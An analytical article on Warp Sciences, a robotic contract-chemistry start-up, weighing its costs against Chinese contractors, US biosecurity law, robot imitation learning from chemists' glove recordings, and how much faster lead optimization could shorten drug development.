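| Analogs made in a year | Equipment cost per analog | Left for labour at a price of $2,000 | Analogs needed per chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,000 | Nothing | Impossible |
| 20,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 250 |
| 50,000 | $400 | $1,600 | About 156 |

The table leaves out solvents, rent, testing and profit, all of which make it harder for Warp to match Chinese prices. Under these assumptions, Warp can't match them as a small laboratory, however good its robots are. It needs both more productive chemists and a great many orders.

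Warp may not have to match Chinese contractors completely. Small American chemistry firms already survive while charging higher prices, presumably because some customers will pay to have the chemists nearby or to keep a valuable molecule out of China. Nexithon Technologies describes Warp's promise as the quality of the best overseas contractors without the American markup. Even if Warp removed only half of that markup, it could take business from other American laboratories. That would make Warp a decent company, but it wouldn't bring much chemistry back from China.

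### What American law restricts

Warp says part of its mission is to build the capacity to discover medicines "here in America". Two US government actions might help it, but both are narrower than they sound.

The BIOSECURE Act became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It restricts federal spending on "biotechnology companies of concern", a category meant for firms that have ties to a foreign adversary's government and pose a risk to national security. An earlier version of the bill named WuXi AppTec, but the final version leaves the government to draw up a list. Federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a listed company, or sign contracts with suppliers that would use them to do the work. Researchers may not spend federal grants or loans on them either.

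If each step takes all the time allowed, the restrictions will take effect in late summer 2028. The Office of Management and Budget has until 18 December 2026 to publish the list, then about six months to issue guidance. Officials then have a year to rewrite the federal purchasing rules, and the ban takes effect two or three months later. Some existing contracts with listed companies can continue for another five years.

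Much of Warp's potential market isn't subject to the law. A start-up that pays for its chemistry with venture capital can keep hiring WuXi AppTec whether or not WuXi is on the list, and a large drugmaker can too if the work isn't part of a federal contract. O'Shei writes that American biotech companies face pressure to bring their chemistry back to the United States. That is probably true, but for most of them the pressure is indirect. A small company often hopes to sell its drug to a larger one, and the buyer may ask where the chemistry was done. Managers may also expect Congress to tighten the law and prefer to move the work before they have to.

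Stanciuc reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to a list of companies that it says are linked to China's military, and that a judge blocked the move in August. Being on the list doesn't stop private American companies from hiring a firm. It mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, though it also damages the firm's reputation.

The ruling also matters under the BIOSECURE Act, because a biotechnology company on the Pentagon's list automatically counts as a company of concern, and its customers don't get the five extra years for existing contracts. While the judge's order stands, WuXi AppTec avoids that automatic designation. The Office of Management and Budget could still list it on other grounds, and a higher court could restore the Pentagon's decision. A drug company planning a two-year chemistry project can't know whether WuXi AppTec will be designated, so Warp can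 offer it some certainty.

Weil also has a practical argument that doesn't depend on the law. According to TechCrunch's report on the launch, as relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI前科学负责人创办Warp Sciences，融资2.15亿美元* (2026), he wants to protect drug development from geopolitical shocks to its supply chain. A sudden trade dispute could strand a programme whose only chemists are in Shanghai. But lead optimization is one of the easier stages to move. No regulator has to approve a new laboratory for making a few milligrams of an analog, whereas moving the production of an approved drug can take years. If a Chinese contractor became unavailable, a company could send its next compound designs elsewhere, though it would lose some time while the new chemists learned which reactions worked.

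Moving the chemists to California also wouldn't remove the dependence on China, because many of the simple compounds that chemists buy as starting materials come from Chinese manufacturers. Warp could carry out all four reactions of a route like the one to imatinib in South San Francisco and still need starting materials from China.

### Competition from everywhere else

Customers who leave China for political reasons don't have to move their work to California, which seems to me the weakest point in the case for Warp. India has a large contract chemistry industry, with firms such as Syngene, Aragen and Anthem Biosciences, and its wages are also far below American ones. It isn't a foreign adversary under the BIOSECURE Act, so a customer whose main worry is the law can hire an Indian contractor at close to the Chinese price.

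The field is crowded. The directory BioPharmGuy lists contract chemistry firms in Hyderabad, Bangalore, Ontario and the north of England, and in Massachusetts, Delaware and Palo Alto, a short drive from Warp. One firm, Agno Pharma, has sites in two Chinese cities and in Oregon and Pennsylvania. Customers could buy American chemistry before Warp existed, but much of the work went to China anyway, which suggests that most of them cared more about price and speed than about where the work was done.

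Warp's answer to this competition is automation. If robots did most of the work, wages would make up less of the cost of an analog, and low-wage countries would have less of an advantage. But Chinese and Indian companies can buy robotic arms too. WuXi AppTec has far more chemists to record and far more reactions to learn from than Warp does, and it could spread the cost of the equipment over many more orders. Warp would need to keep a lead in the software that runs the robots, and Paluri's experience and the $215 million could help most with that.

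Cheap automation also depends on the robots working without much help. O'Shei warns that thick liquids, sensitive reagents and unpredictable yields require much more flexibility than ordinary factory automation does. The savings soon disappear, O'Shei adds, if a person has to step in whenever a reaction fails or a vessel gets dirty. In the calculation above, a chemist on an American salary who spent half the week helping the robots would have to make up the lost work in the other half.

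## Can robots learn medicinal chemistry?

Warp wants its robots to learn bench work by copying chemists, so that it doesn't have to build a special machine for each task or program every movement. The launch reports describe the plan in pieces. Put together, it has five steps:

1. A customer orders a set of analogs, and Warp's chemists make and test them largely by hand.
2. The chemists wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves, so each order also produces a recording of what their hands did and how hard they pressed.
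3. Warp uses the recordings to train robots on particular laboratory tasks.
4. The robots take over more of the synthesis and testing, and people step in when something goes wrong. According to 凤凰网, Warp hopes to run the robots around the clock.
5. The results of the experiments train AI models of chemistry, which help to design the next experiments.

The reports don't cover which tasks Warp's robots can already do, how many arms it has bought, or when it expects them to do most of the work. They also differ on the goal. Stanciuc describes a fully automated lab, but the investor's blog post that Kumar summarizes mentions only labs "built for increasing automation". Partial automation is much easier to reach, because a contract laboratory saves some money each time a robot reliably takes over one tedious job.

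The plan depends on two kinds of data, which the coverage tends to treat as one. In the last reaction on the route to imatinib's methyl analog, for example, a chemist joins an amine to an acid. Cameras and gloves record how the chemist scoops the powder, steadies the vial and tightens the cap. Instruments record how much product the reaction gave, how pure it was, and what else was in the flask. The plan needs both because the recording of the chemist's hands would look much the same if the reaction had failed, and a robot can't learn to open a bottle from a list of yields.

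Weil's argument about data mainly concerns the outcomes of experiments, whereas the gloves are mainly for the robots. Warp could succeed with its robots and fail with its chemistry models, or the reverse. Good robots would make it a cheaper contractor even if its models were no better than anyone else's, and it could build good models from experiments that people did by hand.

Recordings will accumulate much faster than reaction results. If ten chemists each wore the gloves for four hours a day, 200 days a year, Warp would collect 8,000 hours of recordings annually. If each chemist also finished one analog a week by a four-reaction route, the group would run about 2,000 successful reactions a year. These numbers are illustrative, but Warp will probably have plenty of data to train its robots years before it has much to train a model of chemistry.

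### How a robot copies a person

In learning from demonstration, a robot's software learns to predict what a skilled person would do next. Each recording pairs many situations s, such as the position of the arm and the vial, with the action a that the person took in each. The software that turns situations into actions is called a policy, π. The simplest method adjusts the policy to minimize the average of ‖π(s) − a‖², the squared difference between its action and the person's.

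Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SAFE-CHEM* and explained why it suits chemistry. The main alternative is to let a robot practise and reward it for doing well, but it is hard to define a reward for every stage of a long procedure, whereas an expert can simply carry out the procedure.

In the experiments in *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026), a robot that replayed recorded movements failed every time it tried to handle test tubes. A grasp can fail if the tube is slightly to one side of its recorded position. A policy that adjusted the robot's movements to what the camera saw succeeded in about 87 per cent of trials. Two other versions of the policy, with different software for connecting images to instructions, succeeded in only 20 and 37 per cent, so the value of recordings depends heavily on how the robot learns from them.

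A policy is least reliable in situations the recordings don't cover. The chemists never held a tilted vial, so if the gripper closes a few millimetres too high and the vial tilts, the policy has no example to follow and its next movement may make matters worse. Jones and colleagues warn that ordinary policies continue confidently in such cases. They trained 15 networks on different samples of the demonstrations and compared their predictions as the robot worked. When the predictions differed widely for more than a moment, a conventional program with fixed rules took over. The combination succeeded more often than a single network at lifting, moving and inserting laboratory objects, and caused fewer serious safety violations.

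Warp could use a similar safeguard, but someone would have to write the backup program for each task, which is part of the work that learning from demonstration was supposed to avoid.

### Why the chemists wear gloves

Most researchers in this field collect demonstrations by guiding a robot's arm or steering it remotely. This records movements the robot can make, but someone has to be paid just to produce the recordings. Warp's chemists will produce them while filling customers' orders, which is a clever way to pay for the data. But a robot's hands differ from a chemist's, so it may not be able to make the same movements.

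The best published test of something like Warp's method comes from the AI research laboratory that Paluri helped to set up at Meta. *OSMO* (Yin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a thin glove with 12 sensors on the fingertips and palm that measure how hard the wearer presses and the sideways force as a finger drags across a surface. The researchers recorded 140 demonstrations of a wiping task, about two hours in all, and used no recordings from the robot itself. The robot succeeded in 72 per cent of its attempts and did better than versions trained on video alone.

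Chemists rely on touch in many tasks, such as tightening a cap without cracking the vial or pushing a needle through a rubber seal. Video was not enough to capture this because very different amounts of force can look the same on camera, so Warp has a good reason to record pressure.

Yin and colleagues made the transfer easier by putting the same glove on a robot hand shaped like a person's. The coverage of Warp mentions robotic arms but doesn't describe their hands. If they are two-fingered grippers, as on many laboratory robots, much of what the gloves record will have no direct equivalent on the robot. Mistakes in wiping are also easy to fix, because a robot that misses a spot can go over it again.

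### Success rates in laboratory tasks

Two larger sets of experiments tested robots on chemistry itself. In *RoboChemist*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025) taught a two-armed robot seven skills, including pouring, stirring and transferring solids, from 400 demonstrations of each. A second AI model planned the experiment, marked on the camera image where the robot should grasp, and checked each step before the robot began the next. In *RoboChemGym*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) generated most of their demonstrations in a simulator and tested robots on tasks of different lengths.

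| Experiment | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Wiping, learned from gloves and a camera | 72% |
| *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* | Handling test tubes | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One skill at a time | 85–100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neutralizing a base with acid, five steps | 40% |
| Li and colleagues, real robot | Weighing a solid, three actions | 42% at best |
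| Li and colleagues, simulation | Three actions | 69% |
| Li and colleagues, simulation | Seven actions | 28% |
| Li and colleagues, simulation | Eleven actions | 1.7% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the robot sometimes completed a task without following good laboratory practice. The researchers scored its technique separately, for example whether it gripped a glass rod at the right point. It transferred solids successfully in 95 per cent of trials but scored only 0.675 out of 1 for technique. The robot also had trouble telling similar containers apart, and a chemistry bench may hold dozens of similar vials. Without the marks on the camera image, it poured between the right two cups in 16 of 20 trials, but in only 5 of 20 when there was a third cup on the bench. With the marks, it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with three cups.

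These results probably understate what Warp could achieve. The researchers used small sets of demonstrations, and most of the best results in the table came from π0, a general robot model first released in 2024. On the real robot, Li and colleagues started with ten demonstrations of each task. Adding 1,000 simulated ones raised average success over three tasks from about 20 to 42 per cent in the easiest conditions. Warp could collect thousands of hours of real demonstrations and use newer models.

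Robots are still far from mastering basic laboratory skills. In *Labimus* (2026), researchers recorded 100 demonstrations per task with a glove-controlled humanoid robot. They had policies for opening and closing an instrument's door and pressing a balance's zero button, but were still evaluating scooping and weighing. In *Pipette* (2026), which covered 12 simulated laboratory tasks, robots had trouble grasping small objects, placing them precisely and keeping steady contact.

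### Thirty operations in a row

Making an analog takes many operations in sequence, so a small failure rate at each one adds up. If there are n operations and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without help is pⁿ, provided the failures are independent. Thirty operations is a modest estimate for one reaction, since just weighing out a powder means fetching a bottle, opening it, scooping, reading the balance and closing the bottle. A route with four reactions, like the one to the methyl analog, might take 120.

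| Success per operation | 30 operations without help | 120 operations without help |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 74% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 89% |

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would still need help with about a quarter of the analogs that take one reaction and more than two-thirds of those that take four.

Real robots may do worse than the formula predicts, because failures aren't independent. If a robot leaves a vial slightly crooked after one action, the vial is harder to pick up in the next. Li and colleagues' simulations fit this pattern. Their overall results imply an average success rate per action of about 88 per cent in the three-action tasks, 84 per cent in the seven-action tasks and 69 per cent in the eleven-action tasks. The longer tasks also involved more objects, which explains some of the drop.

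Showing that a robot is reliable enough also takes a lot of testing. Zhang and colleagues' robot stirred a solution successfully in all 20 trials, but a robot that succeeds only 86 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of doing that. To be similarly confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand operations, Warp would need about 3,000 successes in a row. A contract laboratory could collect that many fairly quickly for a common operation such as capping a vial, but not for a rare one.

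However, robots can save a great deal of labour even if they sometimes need help. If each operation succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a 30-operation analog needs help 0.3 times on average. If a chemist spends half an hour fixing each failure, that is nine minutes per analog. At 90 per cent, it is an hour and a half, still far less than the week a chemist might spend making an analog by hand.

This calculation assumes that the robot detects its failures and that someone can fix them. A dropped pipette tip delays the work by a minute, but a spill after the third reaction can delay it by a week. If the robot adds the wrong amount of a reagent and nobody notices, the customer may get a false result. Failures also matter more at night, when nobody is there to help. The key figure to get from Warp is therefore how many minutes of human help each analog takes, including time spent redoing failed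 ones. The coverage doesn't include this figure.

### The hard parts of a synthesis

Weighing a solid is harder than it looks because powders vary widely. Some flow like sand, while others clump, stick to the spatula or jump off it because of static. A chemist adjusts without thinking. Robots can already weigh powders with dispensing machines, but someone has to fill the machines, and they work best with powders that flow well. A drug programme uses many different starting materials in small amounts, so loading the machine can take longer than weighing the powder by hand.

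Some reagents react with water or oxygen in the air, and a few catch fire. Chemists keep them under nitrogen or argon and transfer them by syringe through a rubber seal. A laboratory can put a robot inside a sealed box full of inert gas, though that slows repairs and leaves less room for equipment. A little moisture often lowers the yield without any visible sign.

Such a mistake would also damage the chemistry data. If a robot lets in damp air and the reaction fails, the failure will look like a fault in the chemistry in Warp's records. A model trained on many such records would learn to avoid reactions that work. Recordings of how the work was done could help, because they might show that the needle came out of the seal too early. This may be the best reason to collect both kinds of data in the same laboratory, since few published experiments come with a detailed record of how someone handled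 the materials. Another company, Transfyr, uses sensors to capture the unwritten knowledge scientists rely on at the bench, according to SynBioBeta.

Purification is already partly automated. Most drug laboratories have instruments that pump a crude mixture through a column of fine particles, where different compounds travel at different speeds, and collect them in separate tubes. Preparing the mixture is harder to automate. A chemist may shake it with water and a solvent, wait for two layers to form and drain off the lower one. Sometimes the layers don't separate, or a solid appears between them. Both layers may be colourless, and the depth cameras many robots use work poorly on transparent glass.

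The hardest thing to automate is probably deciding what to do when a reaction goes wrong. An experienced chemist who finds half the starting material left after a night's heating might add more reagent, change the solvent or give up on the route, depending on what the analysis shows. Recordings of hands show what the chemist did next, but not why. Warp could ask its chemists to explain such decisions aloud or in writing, and a language model could learn from the explanations. It's unclear from the coverage whether Warp does this.

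Zhang and colleagues' system did recover from some failures, because it repeated a step until the second model judged it complete. In the neutralization experiment, it kept adding acid until the pink indicator turned colourless. This approach works when extra attempts do no harm. Many reactions need exact quantities and timing, and the researchers acknowledge that their robot couldn't do tasks that required either. It also couldn't assemble apparatus.

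Warp can avoid some of these problems by choosing which reactions to run. Many analogs differ only in the last piece the chemist attaches, and joining an amine to an acid is one of the most dependable reactions. A robot could make dozens of these analogs with the same few operations, using ordinary automation to handle liquids and learned skills only for the awkward steps. But if robots made those analogs cheaply and everything else stayed expensive, customers would be tempted to order what the robots could make. The imatinib chemists would have ended up with many variations at one end of the molecule, but perhaps not the methyl group that solved their problem.

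### Earlier robotic laboratories

Companies and universities have been automating chemistry for many years, mostly with purpose-built machines. MIT's *Guided by AI, robotic platform automates molecule manufacture* describes a 2019 system in which AI software proposed routes from published reactions and a robotic arm connected small reactors through which the chemicals flowed. The system made 15 drugs and similar compounds, but chemists had to supply practical details that the software left out, and someone had to prepare the solutions.

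The same year, Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow published a system that translated a written procedure into code and ran it on pumps, flasks and filters. It made three known drugs, including sildenafil, sold as Viagra, with yields similar to manual synthesis. Cronin's company Chemify grew out of this work and opened an automated plant in Glasgow in 2025. Tubes carry the liquids between vessels, so Chemify's method needs no robot hands. People still have to connect the equipment and supply the reagents, and reactions with hard-to-handle solids may not suit the tubes.

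In January 2020, Eli Lilly tried to put the whole cycle in one building by opening a laboratory of about 11,500 square feet in San Diego with Strateos, a company that ran robotic laboratories for remote users. Chemists could order synthesis, purification and testing over the internet, while staff at the site stocked and maintained the machines. Strateos never became a major supplier of analogs to other drug companies, which kept sending most of their outsourced chemistry to contractors with human chemists.

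Remote laboratories also require chemists to change their habits. A chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, which planned a $50 million laboratory for users to control with code, told Scientific American that he was nervous his colleagues wouldn't use it, because they would have had to plan experiments for a place where they weren't present. He helped develop Coscientist, an AI system for running experiments, partly for this reason. Warp should have less trouble, because its customers can send drawings of molecules just as they do now, whether people or robots make the molecules.

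Exscientia, a British company that designed drugs with AI, built a robotic site at Milton Park, near Oxford, to make and test its designs. Robots were meant to do much of the routine bench work, while people would supervise and handle the chemistry the robots couldn't. Recursion, an American drug company, took over Exscientia in November 2024. Unlike Warp, Exscientia also depended on the success of its own drugs, so the sale doesn't prove that the robots failed.

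All of these projects got useful work out of their machines, but none made human chemists unnecessary. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) similarly finds that, across the field, most systems suit narrow procedures and depend on human supervision. Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview with Ginkgo's chief executive describes the underlying problem as "high-mix, low-volume" work, in which a laboratory does many different things a few times each. A medicinal chemist may never make the same analog twice, whereas a car factory can spend months perfecting one weld because it will repeat it a million times.

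### Medra's hundred arms

Medra, a San Francisco company, is the closest working example of Warp's general approach. It uses general-purpose robot arms with cameras near the grippers, and its software lets them operate instruments designed for people. According to Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*, Medra has about a hundred arms in a 38,000-square-foot building, 45 employees and five customers with experiments scheduled. Bloomberg Law's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025) puts its total funding at $63 million, less than a third of what Warp raised, and reports an agreement with the drug company Genentech.

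Medra's founder, Michelle Lee, first tried to sell a standard box for growing cells. Every laboratory wanted the work done differently, so she ended the trials in 2024 and rebuilt the system to be adaptable. More than 85 per cent of customers now arrive with a request Medra has never handled. This supports Warp's choice of flexible robots over fixed machines, although Nautilus points out that robots are still notorious for failing outside controlled settings.

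Reports differ on how much Medra can automate. R&D World relays Lee's claim that the robots can operate more than 75 per cent of the instruments scientists already use. According to Core Memory, Medra could reach 75 per cent if it succeeds, compared with about 5 per cent for conventional automation. Operating an instrument is only part of an experiment. People still open boxes and load supplies, and the system can't tell one colourless liquid from another.

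That last weakness matters less to Medra than it would to Warp. Medra's arms have mainly been testing whether antibodies bind to their targets, which involves standard plates and watery solutions. With barcodes and careful tracking, a robot can identify which liquid should be in a vial, and that is often enough in biology. In synthesis, the chemist also needs to know what the liquid has turned into. Medra's success so far is therefore better evidence that robots can do Warp's testing than that they can do its chemistry.

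Medra's robots have also helped to find a fault in a customer's experiment, Lee told Core Memory. The customer's antibodies seemed not to bind at all. Medra's software narrowed the cause to two possibilities, designed a test to distinguish them and suggested an extra mixing step. Binding rose from zero to more than 70 per cent. This is a single account from the company's founder, but it illustrates what Warp hopes to gain by recording how an experiment was done as well as its result.

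### What one customer's molecules teach about another's

The recordings of chemists' hands should be useful for every customer, because opening a vial is the same job whatever is inside. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this when their robot learned to grasp a glass rod and could then pick up test tubes and beakers. Skills may transfer less well to thick or sticky materials, but Warp's customers don't need to work on similar molecules for its robots to improve.

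Reaction results transfer less easily. A customer might order 300 analogs that share a core and differ only at one end. Warp would learn a lot about that core from the results, but much less about the reaction in general than it would from 300 unrelated molecules. Its dataset could therefore be large but cover only a few kinds of chemistry.

How well a compound dissolves, or how fast liver enzymes destroy it, depends on general properties, so a model can learn something from one programme that helps with the next. But a compound's effect on the protein ABL does little to predict its effect on an unrelated protein.

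Warp could measure this by training a model on every customer's programme except one and checking how well it predicts the results of the one left out. The usual method, which sets aside a random tenth of the data for testing, would probably overstate the model's accuracy, because near-identical analogs from the same programme would appear in both the training and test data. No one seems to have published results from the stricter test for a contract laboratory that works like Warp, so claims that its models will improve with every customer remain unproven.

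It is also unclear from the coverage who owns the reaction results, failed experiments and recordings, and therefore what Warp may keep. Warp might copy Medra's arrangement, in which customers own the sequences, targets and drug candidates, while Medra keeps what it learns about the process, such as the angle of a pipette or how long to mix a sample.

That division would work well for Warp's glove recordings, provided nobody filmed the labels or the structures on a computer screen. It works badly for reactions, because a model can learn little from apparent process knowledge, such as the best temperature for a reaction, without knowing which of the customer's molecules were in the flask.

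As a compromise, a contract could let Warp train on a compound's results once its structure was public. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, and a drug patent often lists many of the analogs a team made. The customer would give up little, and Warp would get the data while it was still useful. But patents don't usually include reactions that gave no product, so the contract would have to cover those separately.

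## How much time faster chemistry could save in one drug programme

Lead optimization is only one stage of a drug programme, so even if Warp's robots work as planned, they would shorten the whole programme by a much smaller proportion than the stage itself. Estimates of this effect usually start from a model that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2010. They used data from 13 large drug companies and Lilly's own records to estimate how long each stage takes and how often a programme gets through it. The table below gives their durations and success rates, as reported in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020). The last column is calculated from the success rates.

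| Stage | Months | Success rate | Programmes entering the stage per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 | 80% | 24.3 |
| Hit to lead | 18 | 75% | 19.4 |
| Lead optimization | 24 | 85% | 14.6 |
| Preclinical, including animal safety studies | 12 | 69% | 12.4 |
| Phase 1 | 18 | 54% | 8.6 |
| Phase 2 | 30 | 34% | 4.6 |
| Phase 3 | 30 | 70% | 1.6 |
| Submission to launch | 18 | 91% | 1.1 |

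The durations add up to 162 months, or 13.5 years, and lead optimization accounts for 14.8 per cent of that. Only about 4 per cent of programmes complete every stage, so a company has to start about 24 to launch one drug.

### Newer estimates

Two later reviews give durations that match Paul's totals exactly. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process* gives 4.5 years for discovery research, and *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* gives 5.5 years for everything before human trials. Because the match is exact, these are probably Paul's figures repeated rather than new measurements that confirm his.

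Joseph DiMasi and colleagues provided a better check in 2016, when they put the time from the first human test to approval at 96.8 months. Paul's figures for the same stretch add up to 96. In 2019 Wong, Siah and Lo found longer trials, lasting 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years for the three phases. If the phases ran one after another, they would take nearly two years longer than Paul's, and lead optimization's share of the total would fall to 13 per cent. In practice, phases can overlap.

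The 24-month figure for lead optimization is harder to check, because companies publish much less about their work before trials. *Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises* found only four firms that had finished the stage. One took less than a year, one took one to two years, and two took two to four years. With the other stages unchanged, lead optimization would make up 8 per cent of a programme's length if it took one year and 26 per cent if it took four.

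Estimates of clinical success vary more. The table adds figures from Thomas and colleagues (2016) and Pammolli and colleagues (2020), both also in Kimmitt and Vieira's review:

| Estimate | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | From phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | 54% | 34% | 70% | 12% |
| DiMasi and colleagues | 60% | 36% | 62% | 12% |
| Thomas and colleagues | 63% | 31% | 58% | 10% |
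| Wong, Siah and Lo | 66% | 49% | 59% | 14% |
| Pammolli and colleagues | 45% | 20% | 31% | About 2% |

Some of the differences come from the counting rules. *The endless frontier?*, by Pammolli and colleagues, treats each pairing of a compound with a disease as a separate project, and generally counts a success only if the project reached the next stage within four years. Small molecules also succeed less often than average. Vieira's 2020 review of drug development costs cites DiMasi's approval rates of 9.3 per cent for small molecules and 28.9 per cent for large ones.

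None of these datasets runs past 2017, but Paul's figures are still reasonable for a rough calculation.

### The speed-up of the whole

The formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used a similar argument about computers with many processors. If one part of a process takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes S times faster:

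S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The share of time saved is f(1 − 1/s). For lead optimization, f is 0.148:

| Change to lead optimization | Months saved | Share of programme saved | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 12 | 7.4% | 1.08 times |
| Ten times as fast | 21.6 | 13.3% | 1.15 times |
| Takes no time at all | 24 | 14.8% | 1.17 times |

A company that could optimize a lead instantly would still need 11.5 years to get a drug to market.

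The same formula applies within lead optimization. If synthesis takes half of each design-make-test-analyze cycle, making synthesis ten times faster would make the whole stage only 1.8 times faster and save about 11 months. To save more, Warp would have to speed up testing too, and its customers would have to decide more quickly what to order next.

Warp could save more time if it also sped up the stage between hit and lead, where chemists make analogs too. Halving both stages would save 21 months, or 13 per cent. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company, which designs drugs with AI, takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a candidate. The industry average is 2.5 to 4 years, so that would save 17 to 35 months. But Insilico is describing its own work, and it credits its design software rather than faster synthesis.

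A year is still worth saving. Companies normally file a patent before trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing, so any time saved after filing gives the company longer to sell the drug without generic competition. Patients with a fatal disease would also benefit from getting the drug sooner.

Time also affects the cost. Paul and colleagues estimated that a company spends $873 million per approved drug, including money spent on drugs that fail, or $1,778 million after adding the 11 per cent annual return that investors could have earned elsewhere. A dollar spent halfway through lead optimization is spent ten years before launch, so it counts as $2.84 (1.11¹⁰) by then. Finishing lead optimization a year early saves a year's return only on the money already spent, which doesn't include the most expensive trials because they come later.

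### Using the time to make better molecules

A better argument for faster chemistry is that a team could still spend the full two years and use the extra cycles to find a better molecule. Two years is enough for about 17 six-week cycles or nearly 35 three-week cycles, so the chemists would get twice as many chances to learn from their results. The programme wouldn't finish any sooner, but the drug might be less likely to fail.

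Reducing failures could matter much more than finishing earlier. If phase 2 success rose from 34 to 50 per cent, a company would have to start 16.5 programmes per approved drug instead of 24.3, about a third fewer. It would need about ten lead optimization projects instead of fifteen, and three phase 2 programmes instead of nearly five.

Better chemistry alone probably can't raise phase 2 success that far, because even a perfect molecule will fail if it acts on the wrong target. *Managing risks in drug discovery* attributes the high failure rate mainly to poor evidence for the target, laboratory models that don't predict results in patients, and a lack of good biomarkers (measurements that track a disease or a drug's effect).

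Kimmitt and Vieira cite a breakdown of phase 2 failures from 2008 to 2010. Lack of efficacy caused 51 per cent, strategic decisions 29 per cent, safety 19 per cent, and problems with how the body absorbed or processed the drug 1 per cent. If better chemistry had turned every failure in the safety and absorption or processing groups into a success, the phase 2 success rate in Paul's figures would rise from 34 to about 47 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those drugs wouldn't work and some safety problems come from blocking the target itself.

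Drugmakers have already solved much of what chemistry can solve. In 1991, poor absorption and related problems caused about 40 per cent of clinical failures. Companies learned to test for these problems during lead optimization, and by 2000 other causes dominated. Overall success rates still fell during that decade. Better chemistry may have kept them from falling further, since companies were also taking on harder diseases and regulators were asking for more.

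Still, a drug can lack efficacy because of the molecule itself, if patients can't tolerate enough of it to block the target properly. Two psoriasis pills, Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib and Takeda's zasocitinib, show how much the molecule can matter. Both block TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. In a phase 3 trial that compared them directly, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, attributes the gap to zasocitinib's greater selectivity and longer-lasting effect. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* gives estimates, from a model of how the body handles the drugs, that zasocitinib blocks about 91 per cent of TYK2 activity over a day and deucravacitinib 24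 per cent.

This is good evidence that more work on a molecule can produce a better medicine. It is weaker evidence about success rates, because deucravacitinib also passed its trials and reached the market. Both programmes would count as successes in Paul's model, which doesn't measure how much a drug helps.

Direct evidence that making more analogs improves clinical results is hard to find. Simply comparing programmes by the number of analogs they made would be misleading, because teams make more when a lead is difficult to fix. The programmes with the most analogs might well have the worst results.

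### Clinical results of AI-designed drugs

Trials of AI-designed drugs offer some indirect evidence. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports on an analysis of about 60 molecules from companies built around AI. The molecules passed phase 1 about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, well above the historical average, but phase 2 only about 40 per cent of the time, close to the historical average. The sample was small and not random.

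One would expect this pattern if AI improved the molecules but not the choice of targets. During lead optimization, chemists can improve many of the properties tested in phase 1, including how the body handles a drug.

Raising the phase 1 success rate from Paul's 54 per cent to 85 would by itself cut the number of programmes started per approved drug from 24 to about 15, a slightly larger reduction than the phase 2 improvement would bring. Starting from Wong, Siah and Lo's 66 per cent, the reduction would be only 22 per cent. Both calculations assume that the extra drugs passing phase 1 would do as well as the others in phase 2.

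Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, has one of the strongest claims to be an AI drug. AI picked out its target, an enzyme called TNIK, and helped design the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a phase 2a trial in China that randomly assigned 71 adults to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

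That is encouraging for a disease in which lung function normally declines. But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. PharmaVoice reported in July 2026 that rentosertib was moving into a 52-week phase 3 trial in China, which should show much more clearly whether the drug works. Even a successful trial wouldn't show how much of the benefit came from the molecule's design and how much from the choice of target.

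Other results are mixed or say little about chemistry:

- Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the candidate didn't get beyond phase 1.
- Recursion cut back its pipeline after disappointing results with two drugs. A third, REC-4881, reduced the growths that lead to bowel cancer in people with a rare inherited condition, by a median of 43 per cent over three months. AI found the new use for REC-4881, but Recursion licensed the molecule from Takeda.
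- Insilico's garutadustat, for inflammatory bowel disease, is in phase 2 in China.

Zasocitinib is the furthest along. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that Takeda's application rests on phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) says a decision is expected in mid-March 2027. If the FDA approves it, some people will call it the first AI-designed drug, though AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for that label. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to physics-based simulations that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began around 2016, against a target that other researchers had already validated, and the tracker adds that Nimbus also used machine learning. Even with these advantages, the drug will have taken about 11 years to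 reach a decision.

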